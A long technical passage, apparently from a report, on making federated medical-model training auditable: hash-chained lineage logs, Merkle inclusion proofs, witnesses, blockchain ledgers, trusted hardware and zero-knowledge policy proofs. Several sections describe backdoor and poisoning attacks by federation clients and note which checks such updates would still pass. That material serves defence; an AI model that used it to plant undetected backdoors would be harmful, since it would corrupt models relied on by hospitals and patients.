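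### Storing the updates or only their hashes

The 1,600 updates in the hospital example take up 160 GB, while their SHA-256 hashes take up about 51 kB. *Enhancing Data Provenance and Model Transparency in Federated Learning Systems* (Gu, Naraparaju and Zhao, 2024) measures how much each option slows down training. In the paper's design, each client adds a row to its own database after every pass through its training data. The row contains the client, the round, the pass number, the model's weights and a hash. The hash covers the weights and the previous hash, so the rows form a chain.

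The experiment trained ResNet-18, an image model of about 44 MB, in a simulation on one machine. Saving the full weights roughly doubled the training time on two small image datasets and increased it more than tenfold on a third, CelebA. Saving only hashes added about 3% on the first two and 44% on CelebA. The relative overhead was higher on CelebA because training took much less time there, so the database accounted for more of the total.

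The eight hospitals wouldn't notice such a slowdown. Each would save one 100 MB file per six-hour round, which takes an ordinary disk seconds. All 160 GB would fit on one inexpensive disk. Storage becomes a real cost with larger models. For a language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, 1,600 full updates would take up about 22 TB.

Someone who has a file can use its hash to prove that the file is the original. If nobody has the file, several questions about version 120 become impossible to answer:

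- Did hospital 3's update contain a backdoor?
- Did the coordinator compute the average correctly?
- What would version 120 look like without hospital 3's update?

Gu and colleagues suggest that an auditor could repeat a client's training and compare the resulting hash with the stored one. The auditor would need the same training data, which the hospital may have had to delete by then. The computation also has to match exactly. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the last digits of some weights and therefore the whole hash. An honest hospital could fail the test unless its software forces a fixed order and the record contains the random seeds.

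As a compromise, each hospital can keep its own 200 updates (20 GB), while the coordinator keeps the hashes and the 200 global models (another 20 GB). In a dispute, hospital 3 hands over its update and anyone can compare it with the hash. But a hospital that sent a harmful update could claim to have lost the file. The federation could instead have the coordinator keep all the updates until an agreed date, such as a year after the final model's release, and only the hashes after that.

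With secure aggregation, only the hospitals can keep readable copies, because the coordinator never receives the unmasked updates.

### Privacy and deletion

An archive of updates is a privacy risk because a thief who copied it could try to reconstruct training data from all 1,600 updates. Encrypting the archive with a key that two hospitals must unlock together reduces the risk, but deleting the files is more reliable.

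Even deletion can fail if the rest of the archive remains. Suppose hospital 3 asks the coordinator to delete its update from round 120. If the coordinator still has the global model and the other six admitted updates, anyone with access to them can compute the missing one:

$$w_{120}^{3} = \frac{n}{n_3}\left(w_{120} - \sum_{k \neq 3} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{120}^{k}\right)$$

The sum covers hospitals 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. The lineage record contains both $n$, which is 73,000, and $n_3$, which is 20,000. The result is hospital 3's update, apart from tiny rounding errors. The coordinator therefore also has to delete either that round's other updates or the global model.

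A record that leaves out the updates themselves can still reveal information. Taking part in a project on a rare disease shows that a hospital treats such patients. If hospital 3's scan count rises from 20,000 to 20,001 on the day after a politician's visit, a reader might guess whose scan was added. A hospital that hashes patient numbers or scan lists needs to mix in a secret random value first, so that outsiders can't guess the data and check the guess against the hash.

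Under European data protection law, patients can withdraw consent and, in many cases, have their data erased. Süwer and colleagues stress that these rights apply fully in federated systems. They acknowledge that FL-Net so far addresses them only indirectly, through measures such as access permissions and local logs. An append-only log makes compliance harder because nobody can remove an entry without breaking the chain.

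The hospitals can avoid most of this conflict by keeping patient-level information out of the shared log. When a patient asks for erasure, the hospital looks up the affected runs in its local log, deletes the scan and removes it from the scan list. The next lineage record contains a hash of the new list. The old hash stays in the log, but once the hospital has deleted the old list and its random value, nobody can test a guess against that hash. The hospital's lawyers would have to decide whether the old hash still counts as personal data.

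The local log is also information about the patient. If the hospital erases the patient's entries, it may no longer be able to show which model versions used the scan. It could keep a note that versions 1 to 120 used a scan that it has since deleted, without saying whose. The hospital may also need to prove to a regulator that it no longer uses the scan. Rizzini and colleagues describe a method in which the hospital commits to each training example separately and then proves, without revealing the examples, that none of them is the deleted scan.

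Deleting the scan and its log entries doesn't remove what version 120 learned from it. To remove that, the federation has to retrain or correct the model, as a later section describes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. Only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who checked the results.

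A fracture model may well fall under this article. George and colleagues explain that an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside conformity assessment.

The duty does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and gives companies more time to meet the high-risk requirements. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The new dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. George and colleagues give the same dates and place medical devices in the later group.

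Article 12 doesn't mention training records. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to log, and suggests identifying the datasets used and numbering each run so that others can reconstruct how the model was made. George and colleagues also link Article 12 to evidence about training, but say their mapping is not a legal assessment. A lineage record alone is unlikely to satisfy the article, since it contains nothing about what happens when doctors use the model on patients.

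Hospitals that plan to sell or certify a model after August 2028 should nevertheless start their lineage records in the first training round. They can add logging to the finished product later, but they can't collect signatures and hashes for rounds that nobody recorded.

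## Keeping the lineage log from being altered

A coordinator that stores the lineage records can also rewrite them. Suppose that two years later it wants to hide that it received hospital 6's update in round 120. It can delete the line from record 120, put the edited record's new hash into record 121, sign record 121 again, and continue this way up to record 200, all in about a second.

Records that each contain the previous one's hash form a *hash chain*. A chain protects the history only if someone other than the coordinator holds one of the later hashes. If hospital 6 saved the hash of record 200, the coordinator can't construct an edited history that ends in the same 32 bytes. But to check record 120 against that hash, the hospital has to download all 81 records from 120 to 200, nearly 6 MB. That is tolerable for one training job but not for a log with millions of entries. With a tree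 of hashes, the hospital can make the same check with a few hundred bytes.

### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

A *Merkle tree* combines the hashes of the entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one value remains, here called the log root. The four entries in this tree are three updates and the record of their round.

```
                log root = H(p, q)
               /                  \
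        p = H(a, b)            q = H(c, d)
        /        \             /        \
       a          b           c          d
       |          |           |          |
   update of  update of   update of   record of
   hospital 1 hospital 2  hospital 3  the round
```

The letters a to d stand for the hashes of the entries, and H(a, b) for the hash of a and b joined together. Code from Sigsum, a project that develops such logs, puts one prefix before an entry and a different one before a pair of hashes. Without the prefixes, someone could present the 64 bytes of a and b as an entry, because their hash would be p.

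Suppose hospital 3 has a log root that the coordinator signed and wants to know whether its update is in the log. The coordinator sends it d and p, which together form an *inclusion proof*:

1. The hospital hashes its own message to get c.
2. It combines c with d to get q.
3. It combines p with q and compares the result with the log root.

The Tor Project describes such a proof as the fewest hashes needed to recompute the root from an entry's hash, its position and the size of the tree. The hospital uses the position to work out whether each hash belongs on the left or the right. To fake a proof for an update it had left out, the coordinator would have to find other values that produce the same log root, which the hash function makes infeasible.

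The eight hospitals' log has 1,800 entries, one for each of the 1,600 updates and 200 lineage records. A tree with 11 levels of pairs has room for 2,048 entries, so an inclusion proof needs at most 11 hashes, or 352 bytes. Doubling the log's length adds one hash to the proof.

A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose hospital 3 saved the log root when there were three entries. At that point the root was H(p, c), because c had no partner yet. Now there are four entries, and the coordinator sends p, c and d:

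1. The hospital computes H(p, c) and compares it with the root it saved.
2. It computes q = H(c, d), then H(p, q), and compares that with the new root.

Both results depend on the same p and c. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged and the coordinator added the fourth after them. For 1,800 entries, the proof needs at most 12 hashes, or 384 bytes.

Both proofs are used on the web, where browsers rely on certification authorities to issue certificates only to a site's real owner. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define public logs of these certificates in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, so that anyone can notice a suspicious one. They intend clients to eventually refuse certificates that don't appear in any log.

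### What a dishonest operator can still do

The operator of a transparency log regularly publishes a *checkpoint*, a signed statement of the log root and the number of entries. The *tlog checkpoint* specification forbids operators from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. The mathematics of the tree doesn't prevent a dishonest operator from doing so, and the operator can also cheat in simpler ways.

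The coordinator can leave an update out of the log. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, so a hospital can't get one for an omitted update. If the hospital has a signed receipt for the update, it can at least prove that the update should have been logged.

The coordinator can also delay an entry. If it logs hospital 6's update a day late, every proof is valid, but round 120 is over and the average doesn't include the update. The federation can prevent this by requiring a checkpoint that covers all the updates before aggregation starts, which gives hospitals time to object.

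Finally, the operator can keep two versions of the log, which is called a *split view*. In round 40, the coordinator records one model in the version for hospital 3 and another in the version for the other seven. From then on it adds new entries to both, and every hospital receives valid inclusion and consistency proofs for as long as the training lasts. The coordinator has to permanently prevent hospital 3 from comparing checkpoints with any other hospital, because together they would hold two signed statements that contradict each other.

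### Witnesses who countersign the log

Hospitals can have *witnesses* make this comparison for them. A witness is an independent server that countersigns the log's latest checkpoint. *tlog witness*, a specification for these servers, describes the procedure:

1. The operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof.
2. The witness checks the proof against the last checkpoint it recorded for this log.
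3. If they agree, it stores the new checkpoint and returns a signature with the time, called a *cosignature*.

Witnesses need only the log's most recent checkpoint, not a copy of the log. The documentation for one witness program on pkg.go.dev describes it as a very lightweight way to detect or prevent split views.

A single cosignature is weak evidence against a split view. According to a discussion on the Sigsum mailing list, it shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness. A witness's first cosignature for a log shows even less, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with. Clients should therefore require cosignatures from several witnesses, and *tlog cosignature* recommends checking for a quorum before trusting an inclusion proof.

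The overlap rule for jointly signed releases also gives the size of this quorum. If each of the eight hospitals runs a witness, five cosignatures per checkpoint are enough to prevent a split view as long as only one hospital cheats. A witness must keep its record of the checkpoints it has signed. If an engineer restores it from an old backup, it may cosign a second version of the log that branches off after the date of the backup.

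The current edition of *tlog checkpoint* recommends ML-DSA-44 for signing checkpoints; an older edition recommended Ed25519. With ML-DSA-44, the evidence for one entry (the coordinator's signature, five cosignatures and an inclusion proof) takes up about 15 kB. A hospital can store this evidence with its copy of the update and show it to an auditor years later, even if the log's server no longer exists.

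### Someone has to read the log

Witnesses check that everyone sees the same log, but they don't check whether its entries are legitimate. Suppose a thief copies hospital 3's private key and submits a poisoned update in its name. The coordinator accepts the signature, the log records the update and the witnesses countersign the checkpoint. Only hospital 3 can recognize that the update isn't its own, so it has to check the log for updates it didn't send.

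Software that reads a log for this purpose is called a *monitor*. Each hospital could run one that goes through the nine new entries after every round and raises an alarm if

- the hospital's own update is missing or has the wrong hash
- another update appears under the hospital's name
- the round has more than one release
- the coordinator refused an update without giving a reason.

A hospital's monitor and its training software have to rely on the same witnesses. Otherwise, according to another contributor to the Sigsum list, the operator can show one version of the log to the witnesses that the software trusts and another to those that the monitor trusts, without anybody noticing.

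An attacker who can't split the log can try to keep the monitor from seeing recent checkpoints. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) considers an attacker who controls every server that a monitor contacts. The witnesses have countersigned checkpoints a to f, but the attacker gives the monitor only a, b and c. These are all genuine, so the monitor reports no problem and misses the malicious entry in checkpoint d. The monitor can detect the delay by checking the time in each cosignature. If the federation produces a checkpoint every six hours, the monitor should alert an engineer when the newest one it has seen is at least two days old.

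### Four ways to run the log

A group can run the log together as a *blockchain* instead of relying on one operator with witnesses. Each server keeps a copy, and the servers follow a protocol to agree on which entries come next. Only named members can take part in a permissioned blockchain, while anyone can take part in a public one, where users pay a fee for each entry.

| Arrangement | Whom the hospitals have to trust | Main cost | How it can fail |
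|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's signed log | The coordinator | One server | The coordinator keeps two versions |
| Log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | A small program at each witness | Too many witnesses collude, or too few are online to countersign |
| Permissioned blockchain | Most of the servers that order the entries | Servers at several members, connected to one another | Too many of these servers collude or go offline |
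| Public blockchain | The holders of most of the stake or computing power | A fee for each entry and a wait for confirmation | Fees rise, or the network replaces recent entries |

None of the four makes an entry true. If the coordinator reports a false test result, a blockchain will preserve the false result faithfully.

How well a permissioned blockchain protects the log depends on its ordering protocol. Hyperledger Fabric, a framework for such networks, has long used a protocol that tolerates crashed servers but not dishonest ones. Version 3.0 was the first to offer a protocol that also tolerates dishonest servers, as long as they make up less than a third of the total. If each of the eight hospitals runs one ordering server, the network can tolerate at most two dishonest servers.

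For these hospitals, a witnessed log is simpler than a blockchain and gives nearly the same assurance. The coordinator already decides which updates to combine, so it can also write the log, provided that it can't change the log afterwards. The IETF Internet draft *CLL* (August 2026) describes this arrangement, in which one party adds and signs the entries and outside witnesses do the checking. A blockchain makes more sense if no member is acceptable as the operator, or if the log also has to handle payments.

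### AuditFL: tickets and deposits on a blockchain

*AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) describes a system in which anyone may join the training and earn money for useful updates. A *smart contract*, a program that every server in the blockchain runs, keeps the accounts. The models and updates stay in ordinary storage, and the blockchain holds only their hashes.

A round works as follows:

1. A client reserves a ticket and pays a deposit.
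2. It trains, uploads its update to the storage service and publishes the hash under its ticket.
3. After the deadline, the coordinator downloads the updates, discards unusable ones, scores the rest and averages them.
4. The coordinator publishes the hash of the new model along with the scores and the list of refunds.
5. The contract closes the round, and clients withdraw their refunds and rewards.

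A client that reserves a ticket and sends nothing usable loses its deposit, which makes it expensive to block places with fake accounts. The contract divides the round's reward pool $R$ according to the scores $s_j$:

$$\text{pay}_j = R\,\frac{s_j^{\gamma}}{\sum_u s_u^{\gamma}}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ lies between 1 and 2. If two clients with scores of 2 and 1 share a pool of 90, they receive 60 and 30 with $\gamma = 1$, and 72 and 18 with $\gamma = 2$.

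The coordinator still computes the average and the scores. An auditor can download the updates, repeat the averaging and compare the hash of the result with the published hash. If the test data are public, the auditor can repeat the scoring too. But the contract doesn't read the stored files, so it can't verify that an update is missing from storage. A dishonest coordinator could falsely report an update missing, which would exclude the client from the average and forfeit its deposit.

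Balla and Lalis tested the system on handwritten digits with up to 200 clients over 12 rounds. Accuracy was exactly the same as without the blockchain, as it should be, because both versions averaged the same updates. The number of transactions for $N$ clients and $R$ rounds followed the formula

$$T = 2 + R\,(2N + 2) + N,$$

which gives 5,026 for the largest run. The models and updates took up 144.9 MiB, about 887 times as much as their hashes. In separate tests with 50 clients, up to half of the updates failed in each round. Every round still finished, and the final accuracy stayed within a few tenths of a percentage point of ordinary federated learning.

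The largest run used 829.7 million units of *gas*, the measure of work on which Ethereum-type blockchains base their fees. Reserving tickets and publishing hashes accounted for 87% of this, or about 300,000 units per update. At that rate, the hospitals' 1,600 updates would need around 480 million units. A federation on a public blockchain can't know its costs in advance, because the price of gas varies. At a billionth of an ether (Ethereum's currency) per unit, the hospitals' updates would cost about half an ether, and at twenty times that price they would cost nearly ten.

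The experiment ran on a local test chain, so it doesn't show how long clients would wait on a public network. Balla and Lalis estimate the wait per round as

$$L \approx (B + k)\,\frac{\Delta}{p},$$

where $B$ is the number of steps that need a new block, $k$ the number of further blocks that users wait for before they rely on an entry, $\Delta$ the time between chances to add a block, and $p$ the probability that a chance produces one. With $B = 3$, $k = 10$, $\Delta = 12$ seconds and $p = 0.63$, a round waits about four minutes. Hospitals that train one round every six hours wouldn't mind.

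*RollupFL* (Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors identified 95% of malicious clients with a blockchain and 65% with an ordinary log. The comparison is not fair, because clients signed their updates only in the blockchain version, and a federation can add signatures to an ordinary log too. The paper also reports a "tamper detection" rate of 92% for the blockchain and 58% for the log, but this is the share of malicious updates the audit caught, not of changes to the log. The timings are somewhat more informative. A round took 44 milliseconds without an audit, 50 with the log and 137 with the blockchain, and the paper attributes most of the extra time to writing to the ledger.

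### Substra: a ledger in use, and its removal

Substra is the best-documented case of a federated learning platform that ran on a blockchain and later stopped using one. The French company Owkin began developing Substra in April 2018 and released it as open-source software in autumn 2019, according to Substra Foundation's *FAQ & Definitions*. The idea came from HealthChain, a research project with French hospitals.

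*Substra* (Galtier and Marini, 2019) describes the platform's original design, in which every organisation ran a server with an identical copy of a ledger built on Hyperledger Fabric. To train on a hospital's data, a researcher entered a task in the ledger, listing the training data and the hashes of the algorithm and input models. Smart contracts checked the task against the permissions that each owner had set. The hospital's server started work only after the task appeared in the ledger, so every computation run through the platform left an entry. The server then recorded the hash of the resulting model in the ledger.

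The largest project to use Substra was MELLODDY, in which ten competing pharmaceutical companies trained shared models to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. The companies treat their test data as trade secrets. In Pistoia Alliance's *Project MELLODDY webinar Q&A*, the project team acknowledged that a central service could have stored the same information. The team chose a ledger so that the companies wouldn't have to trust an operator who could change the entries. Owkin's *Federated learning in healthcare* (May 2021) presented both MELLODDY and HealthChain as examples of collaboration through such a ledger.

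The ledger was one of several safeguards. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács et al., 2022) reports that an outside firm audited the whole platform, and that at least three of the companies had to review every later change to the code. Secure aggregation hid each company's contribution from the central server, which Owkin managed. In its third year, the platform completed 219 training plans with a computing budget of about $1.2 million. By then Substra could coordinate tasks through either a ledger or a central component. The paper describes both options but doesn't specify which one these runs used.

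Owkin initially believed in blockchain-based coordination, but by August 2022 it had found the approach better suited to simulations than to real projects (*Federated learning*, 2022). It gives two reasons. First, the hospitals in HealthChain needed a strong contract anyway before anyone could join, which made a system for parties without mutual trust redundant. Second, hospital firewalls accept connections only from approved addresses, so if all members connected directly, every hospital would have to approve each newcomer and add it by hand. Owkin concluded that such a network could not grow.

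Substra's developers later dropped the ledger mode from the software. They removed it from the documentation in version 0.35.0, according to Substra's *Releases*. On 5 February 2024 they archived *hlf-k8s*, the code that set up the Fabric network, and noted that version 0.34.0 was the last to use it. They gave no reason in either place. Owkin's article may explain the decision, but it appeared well before the removal and doesn't announce it. Some reviews are out of date; *Integration of Federated Learning and Blockchain in Health Care*, a 2026 tutorial, still lists MELLODDY as a blockchain-based deployment.

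In the current version of Substra, a central orchestrator, which the project calls the "single source of truth", stores its data in a PostgreSQL database. The administrator of an ordinary database can usually edit it, and the MELLODDY team wanted to avoid that risk.

Owkin's argument about contracts is sound but incomplete, because a hospital needs evidence of a breach to enforce a contract. A witnessed log can supply that evidence and avoids most of the network problem. Connecting eight hospitals directly to one another takes 28 links, while a coordinator that collects cosignatures needs only one link to each hospital.

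### Keeping old signatures credible

A log also helps if the signature scheme is broken long after training. Suppose someone breaks Ed25519 in 2034. An attacker could then compute hospital 3's old private key from its public key and sign a poisoned update dated March 2027. Nobody could tell this signature from a real one, so hospital 3 could also deny updates it really sent.

The date of a log entry can show whether a message is genuine or was forged later. If witnesses cosigned a checkpoint in March 2027 that covers a message, the message existed seven years before anyone could forge it. The attacker's message has no inclusion proof for that checkpoint. But if the witnesses also used Ed25519, the attacker can forge their cosignatures and fabricate a whole log with old dates.

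The federation therefore has to renew the evidence while the old algorithm is still secure:

1. In 2030, for example, it collects the log entries, the old checkpoints with their cosignatures, and the certificates and revocation lists needed to check them.
2. The witnesses, or a commercial timestamping service, sign the hash of this collection and the current date with a stronger algorithm.
3. Before that algorithm becomes doubtful, the federation repeats the procedure and includes the earlier timestamps in the new collection.

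An auditor in 2040 checks the timestamps from newest to oldest. If the newest timestamp's algorithm is still secure, the collection existed on the date of that timestamp. If the previous timestamp's algorithm was still secure on that date, nobody could have forged the previous timestamp by then. The auditor repeats this check back to 2027. One timestamp covers all 1,800 entries, so a renewal with five ML-DSA-87 signatures takes up only about 23 kB.

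Hash functions can fail too. An attacker may then be able to construct a different file with the same hash, and a new signature on the old hash doesn't prevent this. The federation has to hash the original files again with a new function before the old one breaks, which it can't do for updates it has deleted. If a hospital later produces what it says is its update from round 120, the old hash will no longer prove that the file is genuine. The Evidence Record Syntax, an Internet standard from 2007, covers how to renew both timestamps and hashes.

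Renewal works only if the federation acts before the break, and it may get no warning. Since OpenAI and Anthropic haven't named the algorithms affected by the weaknesses they announced in December 2026, checkpoints in a log that starts now should carry both Ed25519 and ML-DSA signatures from the first round. The hospitals can also print the 64-character log root in their annual reports, because an attacker who can forge every signature still can't change the copies in libraries.

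## Checking that training and aggregation were done as recorded

Signatures and logs don't show whether a hospital trained honestly. Hospital 3 can train on scans with falsified labels or report 20,000 scans that it never used, and its update will still pass every signature and hash check.

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. One malicious but authorised participant, selected for a single round, sent an enlarged update that replaced the global model with a backdoored one. The new model immediately reached 100% accuracy on the attacker's task, which was to give cars with a certain feature, such as green paint, a label the attacker had chosen.

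In a 2026 experiment, George and colleagues tested a cruder attack on a model for handwritten digits. In two of the 100 rounds, 20 of 100 clients sent a model that answers "0" to every image. Final accuracy was 33.1% when the server accepted every update, and 49.4% when it refused updates that led to too high an error. The attack has no hidden trigger, so lost accuracy is the only measure of its success. Even the better result is low for such an easy task, possibly because each client trained on only six images per round.

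A signature stops neither attack, but it identifies the sender. If the coordinator has kept the signed updates, an engineer who finds a backdoor can test each update from the affected round separately. The hospital whose key signed the harmful update can't deny that it came from someone with access to that key, and can start looking for an intruder. With secure aggregation, the engineer has only masked values and can't run these tests.

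### Seven claims, and how many systems support them

Rizzini and colleagues divide what participants may have to prove into seven claims, four about clients and three about the coordinator. For each claim, the table shows how many of the 13 systems in their review support it, how easy they consider it to implement, and what its overhead depends on.

| Claim | Systems (of 13) | Ease (5 = easiest) | Cost grows with |
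|---|---|---|---|
| *Clients* | | | |
| The client used the dataset it registered | 2 | 4 | Dataset size |
| The client trained as agreed | 6 | 1 | Model size × dataset size × passes through the data |
| The update meets the conditions for admission | 5 | 3 | Model size |
| The evidence belongs to this round and no other | 1 | 5 | Nothing (constant) |
| *Coordinator* | | | |
| It admitted exactly the updates that passed | 2 | 4.5 | Number of clients |
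| It combined them correctly | 10 | 2 | Number of clients × model size |
| It showed everyone the same result | 3 | 5 | Nothing (constant) |

Few systems support the two claims rated easiest, but the eight hospitals can already support both without advanced cryptography, by signing the round number and comparing model hashes. Receipts and a published list of included updates also provide much of the evidence that the coordinator admitted the right updates.

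The counts need some caution. Rizzini and colleagues searched Google Scholar and other engines for phrases such as "verifiable federated learning", and also used AI research tools. They kept only systems with a central aggregator that rely on zero-knowledge proofs (seven systems) or TEEs (six) rather than plain signatures. They acknowledge that their ease ratings are subjective estimates.

The figure for round binding is probably too low even for this sample. The one system counted appears to be VerifiableFL, but the review's text also describes two others, VPFL and Sentinel, as detecting replayed submissions. Adding a round number to a signed message is hardly enough for a research paper, so the counts may partly reflect what researchers choose to write about.

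Some claims mean little on their own. A proof that hospital 3 trained as agreed is weak if the hospital can pick different data for every proof, so it should come with a registered dataset. A client can meet the conditions for admission without any training by making up an update with numbers within the limits. A hospital that registers falsely labelled scans and trains on them exactly as agreed can prove both its data and training claims and still poison the model.

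### VerifiableFL: a signed record of every step

A coordinator could require every hospital to train inside a TEE. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) raises two problems with this. First, an ordinary attestation describes the program at startup, so it doesn't show whether a hospital skipped a data-cleaning step in round 57. Second, the software in a TEE holds secret keys, such as those for its encrypted connection, and someone who extracts such a key through a side channel can pose as the TEE and send false results.

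They propose what they call an *exclave*, a protected area that keeps others from interfering with a program but doesn't try to hide its data. The machine's operator may read everything in it. The only secret is a signing key, which stays in a separate security processor. After each step of the training, this processor signs a record with hashes of the step's inputs, code and output. For hospital 3 in round 120, the records could look like this:

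```
step                      inputs               code   output
hospital 3: training      e1a4 (version 119)   5c07   8f30
                          19af (dataset)
hospital 3: add noise     8f30                 77e1   d3b7
coordinator: average      d3b7, six others     d90b   2a6e
coordinator: release      2a6e                 c4a9   b74d (version 120)
```

An auditor verifies the signatures and connects two records wherever the output of one is an input of the other. The result is a graph that leads from the finished model back to the datasets. The auditor can then check that:

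- every code hash is on the list of approved programs
- every input comes from a recorded step. If someone altered update d3b7 in transit, the averaging step would list a hash that no other step produced.
- the graph has the expected shape. If hospital 3 skipped the noise, 8f30 would appear among the inputs of the averaging step. If the coordinator dropped hospital 7's update, that update would lead nowhere.
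- each hospital's dataset hash stays the same from round to round
- the dataset came out of the agreed cleaning program, if there is one.

Nobody has to trust the server that stores the records, because changing a record invalidates its signature and a missing record leaves a gap in the graph.

The auditor can also detect equivocation, because hospital 3's next training record would list a different model from the one the coordinator released. But if the audit takes place after training, a coordinator that used the model-inconsistency attack will already have the update it wanted. Exclaves also don't hide the updates from the coordinator, which can read the memory of its averaging program, so the hospitals would still need secure aggregation.

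A record proves only that the code produced this output at least once. A hospital could perhaps run the noise step many times and submit the result it likes best. The program could prevent this by taking its random seed from another party and recording the seed as an input.

Guo and colleagues built a prototype on NVIDIA's FLARE and trained six models with four clients for ten rounds each. The models ranged from a five-layer image network to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Training was about 5 to 11% slower than without protection. Running FLARE in protected virtual machines without the step-by-step records slowed training by 1 to 7%, so the records account for only part of the difference. Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds, and hashing 1 GB of data took 687 milliseconds. Each step runs in its own virtual machine, so the prototype also spent time moving models between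 them.

Auditing was also fast. With artificial records for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, verifying the signatures and building the graph took 19 seconds, and the records took up 162 MB. Auditing the eight hospitals' 200 rounds would take well under a second.

Rizzini and colleagues give a much higher overhead for GPT-2, 866 seconds per round. This seems to be a misreading of Guo and colleagues, who report 8,659 seconds for the training step over ten rounds. The 866 seconds is therefore the total time for a round of training, including the work that an unprotected system would also do.

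The main obstacle is the hardware. On the AMD processors that Guo and colleagues used, a protected virtual machine needs a secret key, shared with the security processor, to request a signature. An exclave would instead use a page of memory that only it and the security processor can access. This change is small, but only AMD can make it because the firmware is proprietary. The prototype imitates the new design with a virtual security chip, which takes about as long to sign but gives slightly weaker protection. The measured overhead of under 12% is therefore probably realistic, but the stronger protection remains untested.

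The design also has limits that new firmware wouldn't remove. Guo and colleagues exclude attackers who physically extract keys from the security processor, and they don't try to detect data poisoned before training.

### Checking only part of the training

Other systems do less of the work in protected hardware. Sentinel, the system in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, trains in ordinary memory and runs on devices as small as a Raspberry Pi. A small recorder in the TEE logs which parts of the program run, in which order, and how the important values change. The learning rate and the loaded data must stay the same throughout, and the weights may change only when the training algorithm updates them. The server can therefore reject an update if an intruder edited the weights directly.

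According to Rizzini and colleagues, each check took about 1.5 seconds on the client and 5.4 milliseconds on the server in a test with a small image model. Labels falsified before the program loaded them would probably pass the check, because the program handles them like any others. Sentinel also relies on an honest coordinator, which limits its use in federations whose members distrust the coordinator too.

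Rizzini and colleagues also describe a 2024 design by Li and colleagues in which the server repeats a random sample of each client's training in its own TEE and compares the results. This requires clients to upload their training data in encrypted form, and many hospitals joined a federation because they are not allowed to do so.

### PoCoFL: proving that an update follows a rule

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require special hardware, but they take a lot of computing time. The prover translates a program into a long list of additions and multiplications, called a *circuit*, and proves that its secret values satisfy every line. PoCoFL, a framework by George and colleagues, keeps the circuit short by not proving the training itself. Clients prove only that the result satisfies a *policy*, a rule the federation agreed on beforehand.

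In the simplest policy, client $k$ commits to its dataset $D_k$ and its update $\Delta_k$. It publishes the update and the sample count $n_k$, keeps the data secret, and proves that

$$n_k = |D_k| \quad \text{and} \quad \ell(w_t + \Delta_k;\, D_k) \le \tau.$$

The first condition requires the sample count to match the committed dataset, so a hospital can't gain weight in the average just by entering a larger number. The second requires the hospital's new model to have an error of at most $\tau$ on the hospital's own data.

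The server checks that each submission is for the current round and model, verifies the proof, and adds the submission to a public list. It then averages the updates on the list and proves that it used each one exactly once with the right weight. An auditor can repeat all these checks years later without seeing any scans.

George and colleagues built versions for four types of federated learning, each with its own policy.

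| Type of training | What the client proves | Time for the client's proof | Time for the coordinator's step | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Low error on its own data, correct sample count | 80 s | 121 s | 0.9 s per client |
| Learning new tasks in sequence | Weights that matter for earlier tasks have changed little | 542 s | 569 s | 3.9 s per client |
| Personalised models | The update follows from the agreed personalisation method | 640 s | 524 s | 3.9 s per client |
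| Encrypted updates | The encrypted update is within the size limits | 2.5 s | 31 s | 7.3 s per round |

Making a proof takes far longer than checking it, so the prover does most of the computation. George and colleagues consider this an advantage for auditors. The encrypted version is much faster because it uses specialised proofs for simple limits instead of a general circuit.

These times come from a powerful server with 32 virtual processors and very small inputs. Each proof for ordinary training covered four images of 28 by 28 pixels. Hospital 3 has 20,000 scans, 5,000 times as many. A round lasts six hours, but if the proof time grew in proportion to the number of images, one proof would take more than four and a half days, even before allowing for larger images and a larger model.

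A federation could reduce the work by having the proof cover only a random sample of the scans. The coordinator would have to choose the sample after the hospital has committed to its data and its update, so that the hospital can't tailor either to the sample.

A valid proof applies to whatever data the client committed to, and George and colleagues state that it does not show whether that data is genuine or representative. Hospital 3 could list every scan three times and still correctly prove that its dataset has 60,000 entries. Registering the dataset when a hospital joins would at least stop it from changing the data later. Hospitals still need receipts, because the coordinator's proof covers only the updates on its own list. The security analysis also assumes that malicious clients and a malicious coordinator don't work together.

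The protection depends on the policy. A limit on the error catches a model that classifies every digit as "0", because it is wrong about nine in ten. A well-made backdoor would probably pass, because it doesn't change how the model classifies ordinary images. George and colleagues did not test this in their poisoning experiment. They also applied the rule directly, without generating proofs, and found a suitable threshold by trial and error.

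A policy can also hold back honest clients, because protecting what the model has already learned limits how much it can learn from new tasks. In the experiment with a sequence of four tasks, the model's final accuracy on the first task was 32.9% with the policy and 18.8% without it. On the newest task, it was 21.4% with the policy and 28.5% without it.

### Input checks, aggregation proofs and training proofs compared

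PoCoFL's policies fall between two older approaches: input checks, which prove a simple fact about an update, and training proofs, which cover every step that produced it. Proofs of aggregation cover the coordinator's work instead. Rizzini and colleagues took the overhead figures in this comparison from papers that used different models and machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

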